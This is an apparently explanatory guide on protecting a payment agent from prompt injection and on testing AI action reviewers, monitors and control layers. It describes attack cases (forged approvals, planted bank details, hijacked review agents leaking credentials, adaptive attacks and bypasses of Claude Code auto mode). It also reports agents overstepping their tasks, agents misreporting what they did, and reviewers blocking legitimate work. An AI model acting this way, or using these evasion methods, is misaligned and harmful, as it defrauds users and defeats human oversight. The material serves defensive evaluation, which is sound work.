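Claude Code's permission settings offer a firmer limit. A deny rule blocks a matching action before the reviewer sees it, and Anthropic specifies that neither the reviewer nor the user's intent can override it. Anthropic explains that the program itself enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt or a project file can change what the agent attempts but not what Claude Code allows. However, a deny rule covers only the actions it describes, so a rule against one deletion command doesn't cover a different command with the same effect.

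Administrators also need to know which of their rules allow exceptions. In auto mode, the reviewer can make exceptions to soft denials, and Anthropic warns that an exception added by an individual developer can override an organisation's soft denial. An organisation that wants a limit to hold for everyone should put a deny rule in the settings its administrators control.

### The invoice agent with these limits

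The company can combine these controls. The planner writes its program from the manager's request, and the reader returns only fixed fields from the email. The payment system requires a stored approval for any amount above €5,000, takes account numbers from the register, and limits smaller payments to €20,000 a week.

| What the attacker plants | Why it loses its effect | What can still go wrong |
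|---|---|---|
| A note in an attachment that payments are frozen | The program looks for freezes in the register, not in attachments | The agent misses a real freeze that nobody has recorded |
| An approval typed into an email thread | The payment system reads only the approvals database | The manager approves a wrong payment |
| New bank details in an email | The account number comes from the register | Someone changes the register |
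| A false result from a malware scanner | The reader opens the file in a sandbox with no tools or network access | The reader returns a wrong amount |
| An instruction to send out the customer list | The reader has no tools, and the agent's account can't open the list | Another agent with wider access reads the same email |

The design still has to catch real warnings. The reader can return one extra field that records whether the email reports a problem. If the field says "yes", the software checks the register and its change log. An outsider can still trigger this check, but can't delay the payment for longer than the check takes.

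An action can follow every rule and still be based on false information. Suppose a supplier sends a €4,800 invoice that matches a purchase order, but only half the goods have arrived. The account is registered, the labels are accurate and the payment is below the approval threshold. Checking the warehouse's delivery record would catch the shortfall, unless someone had recorded the delivery incorrectly. In that case the company would overpay by €2,400, and the weekly cap would limit the total loss from similar errors to €20,000 before someone reviewed the accounts.

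### Maintaining the rules and using judgement where they are too coarse

People tend to write broader permissions than they need. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had created rules allowing shell commands. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect because a program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is running so that they can't bypass the reviewer, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

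Narrow rules take more work to maintain because suppliers change banks, staff change jobs, and a new payment tool may arrive with no rule. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and update its policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well. A company can reduce the work by starting with the few actions that move money, disclose data or delete records. Each rule needs an owner, and a new tool should have no access until someone has written a rule for it.

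Even well-maintained rules can't anticipate every mistake. Anthropic describes three mistakes by its own agents that its action reviewer stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control.

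A fixed rule could have prevented each of these. OpenAI's network settings, for example, block a public text-sharing site. But someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and some versions would also have blocked legitimate work, since engineers sometimes shut down many processes at once and administrators assign powerful roles. The reviewer, however, could compare the action with what the user had asked for.

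The invoice agent's company can use a reviewer in the same way. If a supplier that normally bills once a month sends three valid-looking invoices for €3,000 in one week, the reviewer can consider the order history and ask a person about them. A rule against frequent invoices would delay suppliers with a good reason to send several. The company should let the reviewer hold payments that the rules allow but not release payments that they forbid. If an attacker misleads the reviewer, a payment must still go to an account on the register and stay within the weekly cap.

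## Deciding whether another check makes the agent safer

The invoice agent's company now has a content screen, an action reviewer, an approvals service and a set of fixed rules. After a near miss, the accounts manager suggests adding a second reviewer. It could only hold payments, not release them, so it seems harmless.

Adding a model to review payments can also create problems. The reviewer reads text, so outsiders have another model to mislead. If it can open files or run commands, anyone who takes it over can do the same. Every payment has to wait for its verdict. Staff may also look less carefully at payments because they assume the reviewer has already checked them.

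These costs don't settle the question, because a check can add weaknesses and still reduce total harm. It is worth having if

harm it prevents > harm from attacks on it + cost of the work it blocks or delays + harm from the care people stop taking

Whether another check makes an agent safer depends on what people would do without it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Codex users frustrated by approval prompts switched to Full Access mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. With Auto-review, sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. A reviewer that misses some dangerous actions still makes those users safer if they would otherwise have had no check.

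How much a check adds depends on which attacks get past the defenses before it. In tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, about 137 of 720 injection attempts (19.03%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in Full Access mode, compared with about 42 (5.83%) in Auto-review mode. The sandbox may account for much of that difference, since Full Access turns off both the sandbox and the reviewer. In Claude Code, the latest models resisted nearly every attempt without a reviewer. No attempts succeeded with the reviewer on, but it had almost nothing left to catch.

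### Review agents with too much access

Some of the best evidence against adding checks comes from a security tool. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed that text from outsiders could take over Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's automated reviewer of code changes. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the hijacked reviewer ran commands and exposed credentials. Two general coding agents, from Google and GitHub, had the same weakness. A project without the security reviewer would not have had this particular vulnerability.

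Anthropic rated the flaw critical and took one tool away from the reviewer. Guan argues that this didn't fix the real problem, because the reviewer still had more tools than a security review needs. Google added warnings to its agent's prompt but didn't reduce what the agent could do, and GitHub called the flaw a known limitation of its design. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that none of the companies published an advisory, so people running older versions got no warning of the risk.

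The invoice company can avoid most of this danger by giving its reviewer very little power. The reviewer only has to return "allow" or "block" with a reason, so it doesn't need the bank login, a shell or a way to send email. An attacker who took it over could make it return a wrong verdict, but would still need the agent to propose a bad payment and the fixed rules to permit it. Like any other software, the reviewer also needs an owner who installs its updates.

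### Reviewers that are slow, or wrong

*From Shield to Target* showed that content an agent reads can greatly slow reviewers that reason before giving a verdict.

A reviewer can also make an attack worse by blocking the response to it. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes tests in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code to run in Claude Code's auto mode. In a few runs, the agent noticed the code and tried to stop it, but the reviewer, which had allowed the harmful process to start, denied the command to stop it.

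Rehberger puts the attack's success rate at 80%, whereas Trajectory Labs recorded zero in 720. The two figures are compatible because Rehberger was looking for a way past auto mode, while Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older model. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports Anthropic's answer that auto mode is a best-effort classifier and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with network controls. That fairly describes what a reviewer can do, but people who read only that auto mode beat human approval in tests could easily expect more.

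For the invoice agent, the equivalent mistake would be adding a reviewer that blocks the agent from cancelling a fraudulent payment still in the queue. To avoid this, the company can let the agent pause its own queued payments without review. A false warning could also trigger a pause, so each pause should alert someone in accounts and end at a set time unless that person extends it.

Reviewers also fail when no attacker is involved. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for its reviewer. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that the reviewer then mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft, and also blocked routine package publishing and credential changes. Four days later OpenAI went back to the old version. In the release note Vaughan quotes, OpenAI attributed the reversal to "a prompting regression". Vaughan's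 description of the false alarms gives no rate, so the size of the problem is unclear. OpenAI had changed only the reviewer's instructions and other parts of its prompt-based setup to catch more dangerous actions, but as with the caution-first instruction, the change stopped legitimate work.

False alarms can weaken security, because people remove checks that annoy them. When OpenAI deployed a separate agent to review code for bugs, it accepted that the agent would find somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a slow or noisy defence. That trade makes sense for a bug finder whose comments developers can ignore. It is harder to justify for a payment reviewer, because some of the extra misses would lose the company money.

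### Checks that only seem to work

A check that isn't working can be worse than none if people rely on it. In one configuration, Claude Code's sandbox was effectively off from 20 October to 26 November 2025. SecurityWeek quotes Guan's complaint that affected teams had no way to know this at the time and received no notice afterwards. The public record of the flaw named a software library that most Claude Code users had never heard of. A team that had relaxed its approval rules because of the sandbox would have been less safe than a team that never had one.

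Other checks run as intended but don't make the agent safer. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a protective instruction in the prompt of a very small open model. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 144 attempts without the instruction and 18 of 144 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Against the most effective group of attacks, the rates were 50% and 46%. In the paper's simulation, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. A stronger model might follow the instruction better, but a developer who uses such an instruction would have to measure that.

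### Illustration: a reviewer that fails with the agent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks fool an agent 5% of the time and fool its reviewer 10% of the time. An attack succeeds only if it fools both:

P(both fooled) = P(agent fooled) × P(reviewer fooled, given that the agent was fooled)

If the failures are independent, the last term is 10% and the joint rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If whatever fools the agent also tends to fool the reviewer, the last term is higher. At 60%, for example, the joint rate is 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%.

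| Out of 1,000 attacks | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the agent | 50 | 50 |
| Fool the reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| Fool both | 5 | 30 |

The reviewer's error rate is the same in both columns, so testing the reviewer alone can't distinguish the two cases. The company has to test it on the attacks that fooled the agent. Even in the worse case, the reviewer stops 20 of the 50 attacks that would otherwise succeed, so it may well be worth keeping. But multiplying the two rates would underestimate the remaining risk in that case by a factor of six.

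### How often real checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a check should block. The checks were four language models and a set of 174 pattern-matching rules.

| Pair of checks | Each check's misses | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
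| The rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two models missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The rules and the model failed almost independently. Yang expresses the difference as the number of independent checks that would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

Here *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two models, *n* = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second model added about as much protection as a third of an independent check. For the rules and the model, *n* is about 2.1.

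A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught none of the dangerous actions that any three of the language models had all missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught a few of those actions, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone.

Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, so these results reflect ordinary variation in a test set. The developers had also tuned the rules on part of the data, and the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an unfamiliar collection. An attacker who studied both checks would look for actions that neither one stops, so "about two independent checks" is an optimistic figure for a company under attack.

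Yang couldn't determine how much of the models' overlap came from hard cases and how much from similarities between the models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two related studies. In a study by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In a later one by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among programs written by five language models achieved less than half the reliability that independent failures would have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. Using a second reviewer from a different company should therefore help, but it won't make the two reviewers independent, and better models may not solve the problem.

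The company's logs won't show it either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two models raise no flag when they agree, even if both are wrong.

Adding a check can reduce misses but increase false alarms, because a payment goes through only if every check allows it. Two reviewers that each block 0.4% of harmless payments can together block up to 0.8% of them, even if the second catches few dangerous payments that the first misses.

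### Counting sources instead of votes

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that, for payment approval, the evidence each check uses matters more than the number of checks. Zanolini had twelve small language models from four model families approve or refuse payments. Each model compared the payment with one of three sources of evidence.

Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through one source and misled only the models that read that source. Three reviewers that all read the supplier's email therefore protect against such an attack no better than one. Attacks that got correct payments blocked worked much more widely. They relied on a false note in the agent's justification, which every model read, and they succeeded on small models from all four families. When Zanolini hid the justification, those attacks lost nearly all their effect. Three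 leading commercial models ignored such notes in all but one case, although one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence appeared to have been tampered with.

The two patterns suggest that the company should pay only if the approving models have read at least two different sources between them. One forged email is then not enough to get a payment approved, and a few unjustified refusals don't stop a correct one. In Zanolini's test, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer against fraud.

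The rule failed in one case, when an attack persuaded so many models to refuse a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from models that read the same source. No rule for combining the twelve models would have handled every attack in the study. Adding a program that compares fields and can't be persuaded by text fixed this for the attacks Zanolini measured. None of these checks would catch a payment that a criminal requested through the manager's account, because the study assumed the request was legitimate.

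The weakest check to add to the invoice agent is a second model that reads the same email summary as the first. Checking the warehouse's delivery records would add a source that the supplier's email can't alter.

### Illustration: failing open and failing closed

Every new check also needs a rule for what the agent should do when the check gives no answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer is down and the agent is about to buy €600 of non-refundable software and reword a draft reply whose earlier versions are saved. Asking a person about either action costs €2 of staff time, and 1% of such actions are normally mistakes.

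| | Purchase | Edit to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of failing closed and asking a person | €2 | €2 |
| Loss if the action is bad | €600 | €1 |
| Expected loss from failing open, with 1% bad | €6 | €0.01 |
| Loss from failing open if an attacker caused the silence | €600 | €1 |
| Better choice | Fail closed | Fail open |

The fourth row matters most. The 1% figure applies to ordinary days, but an attacker who can slow or crash the reviewer will choose when the outage happens and which action it affects. Failing open on the purchase would let that attacker bypass the check. For the edit, failing open does less harm than failing closed, even if every edit made during the outage is bad.

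This holds only if the edit is reversible. Staff can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds, but perhaps not before a payment has gone to the wrong account. The company should therefore classify actions by what can happen before anyone notices.

Failing closed creates its own problems when the action is urgent. If a missed payment would stop deliveries and the reviewer doesn't respond, the system should send the decision straight to a person who can make it, and show them the due date. That person also needs to know whether the reviewer denied the payment or timed out, so the system should report the two separately, as Codex does.

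### Accepting, changing or removing a check

The accounts manager's proposal can go through the following steps.

1. **Find what the present checks miss.** The company collects past mistakes and test cases that got through everything it has, and runs the proposed check on those. It records how many the new check catches, how many harmless payments it newly blocks and how long it takes. If the check sends cases to a person, they count as caught only if people handle them well. In Yang's study, one model asked for human review in 47 of the 560 dangerous cases, and the decision whether to count such requests as catches reversed five of the conclusions.

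2. **Limit what it reads and what it can do.** The check gets its own account and only the evidence its verdict depends on, without outsiders' free text or the agent's justification unless it needs them.

3. **Set a time limit and a result for silence.** The limit comes from how long the check takes on normal work, with some margin. For each kind of action, the company writes down whether it proceeds, waits or goes to a person once the limit passes. Retries need a limit too, or a slow check can hold up the whole queue.

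4. **Name the person who takes over.** That person sees the proposed action, the reason for the block and the deadline, and can permit that one action without loosening the check for later ones. Codex's one-retry override works this way. If the named person is away, a deputy decides.

5. **Keep a record of denials.** Each entry contains the action, the reason, the version of the check, the time it took and what happened next. The version matters because a supplier can change a model without notice. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to one model with a different version from the one requested. Timeouts and overrides get their own entries. Codex's list for overriding denials holds only the ten most recent in a conversation, which is enough to fix a mistake on the spot but not to study a month's work. Trębacz and colleagues also monitor added delay, the share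 of requests the reviewer rejects and the commands it flags most often.

6. **Test every change before it goes live.** The company reruns saved cases, both harmless and dangerous, after any change to the check's model, instructions or inputs. It then tries the new version on a small share of the work and keeps the old one ready. A few dozen saved examples of ordinary code uploads might have exposed the July problem in Codex before release.

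If the record shows many overrides of the same harmless action, OpenAI advises changing the boundary before telling the reviewer to be more lenient. The change is a narrow rule that lets the routine action through without review, so the reviewer stays as strict as before for everything else.

A reviewer that hasn't blocked a fraud all year may be useless, or there may have been no fraud to block. Before removing it, the company should try it on test cases that the other checks miss. If it catches none of them, or if another check now catches the same ones at lower cost, the company can remove it and should withdraw its credentials at the same time. A check is easiest to remove when its verdict can't affect anything. Codex used to run its reviewer even in Full Access mode, where no action needed approval, and Vaughan (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped those reviews in version 0.153.0.

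Suppose the company applies these steps to both options, using 40 test payments that its current checks let through. The second reviewer catches three of them and blocks one harmless payment in 200. The delivery lookup catches eleven, all bills for missing goods, and delays a payment only when the warehouse hasn't yet recorded a delivery. The company adds the lookup first, then tests the reviewer again on the remaining 29. If the lookup already caught the reviewer's three, the reviewer won't catch any more of the test payments.

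## Testing the checks and reading the results

The company picked its 40 test payments because the existing checks had let them through, so it can't use them to measure how often those checks succeed. To measure that, it has to test the invoice agent with every check switched on, in a copy of the accounts system where no real money can move. It can take attacks from existing benchmarks, or hire testers under a written agreement that lists the systems they may access.

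### Three versions of each task

An agent that leaves a suspicious invoice unpaid may have recognised a fraud, but it may also have crashed or be holding every invoice it sees. Xiao's paired tasks, which compared a clean task with one containing a false warning, partly distinguish these explanations, and adding a version in which the risk is real resolves the remaining ambiguity.

| Version | The email | The supplier register | Correct result | What a failure shows |
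|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | An ordinary invoice | No freeze | The agent pays | The agent can't do the task |
| Attacked | The same invoice, with a note that payments are frozen | No freeze | The agent checks, then pays | Over-abstention |
| Real risk | The same invoice and the same note | A freeze | The agent holds the payment | A missed danger |

The last two versions differ only in tone, so an agent that judges the note by its tone will fail one of them. Forged approvals need the same kind of test. The company can use the same email claiming the manager's approval in two runs, one with a matching entry in the approvals database and one without. An agent that refuses whenever an email mentions approval will fail the run with the matching entry.

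The tester then has to confirm that the agent saw the planted content. Xiao left out task pairs whose interfaces would have dropped the warning. If those pairs had stayed in, the agents would have appeared to resist warnings they never received. The log should therefore show what the model read before it acted and where each attack stopped, whether at the content screen, the agent, the reviewer or a fixed rule.

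Testers can also mistake a broken run for a resisted attack. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents that use tools, reports technical failures such as crashed sandboxes as a separate rate, and drops a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5%. The company's own checks, however, are part of the system under test, so if one times out, the tester should score the run by what happened to the payment.

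### Scoring actions as well as words

Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes carry out a task but report that they held back, so an agent's account of what it did isn't reliable enough to score. For the invoice agent, the tester can read the result from the test bank's ledger instead.

It also helps to record attempts separately from completed actions, as *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) did for 306 attacks on agents that use a computer or browser. If an agent tries to carry out a harmful task but fails, the attack has still deceived it, and a more capable agent might have succeeded. In the invoice test, an attempt is a request for a bad payment and a completed action is money leaving the account. The difference between the two counts shows how much the later checks contributed.

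Cao and colleagues had three language models judge each run and took the majority verdict. That is reasonable for questions such as whether a reply misled a supplier, but software can compare a payment with the register more reliably than any model.

Some bad results would occur without an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that detect injections, ran the same models on harmless documents and subtracted the rate at which the unwanted behaviour appeared there. If the invoice agent misreads 2% of clean invoices and 3% of attacked ones, the attack accounts for about one percentage point. The study also tested injections on live models before counting one that a detector missed as a working attack.

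A tester can check for leaks by planting a fake secret and seeing whether it turns up where it shouldn't. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents from the UK's AI Security Institute, does this in a sealed environment with no network connection. Its April 2026 version has 35 tasks with injections and ten harmless ones, and it reports no false positives in any run. Ten harmless tasks are too few to establish that false positives are rare, but many benchmarks don't count them at all.

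The final report should give both error rates for each kind of harm. NIST tested an agent on five harmful tasks, from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied greatly between tasks, and some of the most damaging tasks succeeded less often. The invoice company would learn little from an average that combines a wrongly worded reply with a €12,400 payment to a criminal.

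### A clean result from 720 attacks

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much a test's design affects what its result means. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or a leak of private data. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

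Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't prepare for them. But Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the reported results don't include that model.

That matters because attacks don't transfer equally in both directions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, attacks tuned to Opus 4.7 should mostly fail against them, but could still work on a less robust model from another company.

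Trajectory Labs also gave both products the same simple browser tool instead of the companies' own browser extensions, so it didn't test the safeguards in those extensions. Anthropic accepts that the results mostly measure the underlying models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning level, while the Claude models ran at one labelled "high". Anthropic published no results for harmless tasks from this evaluation, and an agent that refused all work would also have scored zero.

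The Codex figure may have been out of date when Anthropic published it on 7 August. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. A company choosing between the products should test the versions it would install.

### What zero successes can establish

Suppose each attempt is independent and succeeds with the same probability *p*. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

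*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find no successful attempts less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call the approximation 3/*n* the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

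But Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario largely repeat the same test, so the attempts weren't independent. NIST's results on five tasks show how strong this effect can be. When NIST tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain on every task. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks evidently failed on all 25 tries.

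Counting each scenario once gives an *n* of 72 and a bound of 4.1% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed. This figure is safer to quote because it doesn't rely on the assumption that repeating an attack is as informative as trying a new one.

| Independent trials with no successes | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
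| 299 | 1% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The table shows why small tests can't support claims of near-perfect security. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) makes the same point about attacks on computer chips: when every observed attack fails, being confident of 99% security takes far more samples. Some statistical software hides this problem because it uses a common method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. If every scenario has the same result, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns against treating a zero-width interval as certainty.

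Repeated runs also make the 5.83% figure for Codex hard to interpret. The 42 successes behind it could come from as few as five scenarios, if the attack worked every time in most of them, or from 42 scenarios where it worked once each. An attacker with ten tries would get through in 7% of scenarios in the first case and 58% in the second. The average doesn't distinguish the two, so testers should publish the number of successes for each scenario.

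Neither bound covers attacks outside the set. Both are calculated as if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, but Trajectory Labs chose them, and nobody can randomly sample attacks that no one has thought of yet. Willison reports that later in August, Rehberger repeatedly got past auto mode with an attack that wasn't in the set, though the samples were small.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A real attacker can try something else when an attack fails, which a test with a fixed set of attacks doesn't capture. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

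Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. Few invoice fraudsters would put in that much effort. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker with fewer resources, who sees only whether an attack worked and gets six rounds of revision. The first four rows of the table below show its results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

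| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a content screen | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter, a content screen | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI, a content screen | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT, which limits tool calls with help from a model | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Marking outside text or repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |

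The two papers used different attackers and models, so the last row isn't comparable with the others. But within each row, the fixed test made the defence look better than it was. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small open model. On average, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

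Defences that use ordinary software to restrict actions have resisted attacks better. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in the tests by Ma and colleagues, although it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Progent, which limits tool calls, let through 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones. That test used a single handwritten attack pattern, so it shows only that this pattern failed.

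A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the fixed attack in *AutoDojo* succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any defence added to that agent would have looked excellent. Testers need to run the attack on the undefended agent too, which also lets them check that the attack works at all. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that never improved against most of the defended models because it had no early successes to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness.

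Attempts by an adaptive attacker also shouldn't be counted as independent trials, because each one could build on earlier ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before it reached the user, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but only if those attacks were independent. *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. After one trial with no success, the upper bound is 95%, which is almost no information. A better reason to trust such a filter is that an attacker can't use argument to change what it blocks. Its main risk is a leak in a form it wasn't written to recognise.

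Authorised testers of the invoice agent should know which checks are in place and have a budget agreed in advance. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document asked. The testers should therefore include vague requests such as "Sort out the overdue invoices" as well as specific ones such as "Pay invoice 2291".

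### Retesting after a fix

Once testers find a weakness, the developer can fix only the reported cases and leave similar ones open. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives more detail on the pilot that led Anthropic to show its reviewer more facts. Apollo inserted failures into real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks, and used a more interactive kind of test. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, with recommendations, and held back a separate set for the retest.

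The drop in the reviewer's overall miss rate from 12% to 7% includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the withheld set is the better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic doesn't give that set's own starting rate. If it was also 12%, catching half of the old misses and losing 2% of the old catches would bring it to

(12% × 0.5) + (88% × 0.02) ≈ 7.8%

The fix would have gained six percentage points but lost nearly two. A retest limited to earlier failures would have missed that loss. Anthropic's summary also gives no false-positive rate for the retest, so it doesn't show whether the fix blocked more harmless work.

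Testers and developers need to agree beforehand on what counts as a catch. Apollo Research asks whether a reviewer should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when the change takes effect. If the invoice agent puts a wrong account number in a draft payment and the reviewer blocks the payment when the agent submits it, the test should count that as a catch because the company has lost nothing, but it should count a block after the bank has sent the money as a miss.

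The withheld set of attacks can be used for only one round of testing. Once the developer changes the reviewer in response to the results, those attacks are no longer independent of the reviewer, so the next round needs new ones.

### From error rates to alarms

How many of the accounts department's alarms will be real depends on both the reviewer's error rates in testing and how often dangerous actions occur. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. Suppose also that its reviewer has the error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code's reviewer, which were 0.4% false positives on staff traffic and 17% false negatives on real overeager actions.

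| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | About 4 | About 40 | About 44 |
| Allowed | About 1 | About 9,955 | About 9,956 |

Only about one in eleven of the reviewer's alarms is real. On a test set with 500 dangerous actions and 500 harmless ones, the same reviewer would raise 415 real alarms and two false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be real. Staff who had seen only that test would expect nearly every alarm to be real, and might stop reading them after the first thirty false ones.

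If the reviewer catches each dangerous action independently 83% of the time, it has a 39% chance (0.83⁵) of catching all five and a 61% chance of missing at least one. Whether that is tolerable depends on the fixed rules behind the reviewer, because letting through a €3,000 payment to a registered supplier does far less damage than letting through a change to the register.

### What to monitor after release

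Trębacz and colleagues track delays, rejections, frequently flagged commands, how often Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, and how often users override Auto-review. A sudden change in any of these is worth investigating. If the invoice agent's reviewer normally blocks four payments a week and then blocks none for a month, someone may have changed its instructions, or the reviewer may have stopped receiving the register results it relies on. If it blocks forty in a day, a new version may be misjudging ordinary invoices, or an outsider may be trying to delay payments.

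None of these counts shows the dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed, because nothing flags them when they happen. Random audits won't find many either. In the example above, about one allowed action in 12,000 is dangerous, so a person reading 100 a week would need more than two years, on average, to find one. The company should instead choose which actions to audit by their risk, starting with every payment to an account that changed in the last month. It can also compare payments with bank statements, delivery records and suppliers' complaints, which may expose a bad payment that every check approved.

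The company can keep its estimate of the false-negative rate current by running a set of known dangerous cases through the test copy each month. If the reviewer catches fewer than before, something has changed. Apollo Research plans to repeat its tests when a developer ships a new version of a reviewer, or when the agents themselves become riskier. The invoice company should also repeat its tests when the agent gets a new tool, or when someone new can write to a field that a check reads.

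Real incidents make the best additions to the test set. If a supplier's payment turns out to have gone to the wrong account, the company can rebuild the case in clean, attacked and real-risk versions and run all three before it changes any check. It can then see whether the current system still makes the mistake and whether the proposed fix would block legitimate payments to the same supplier.
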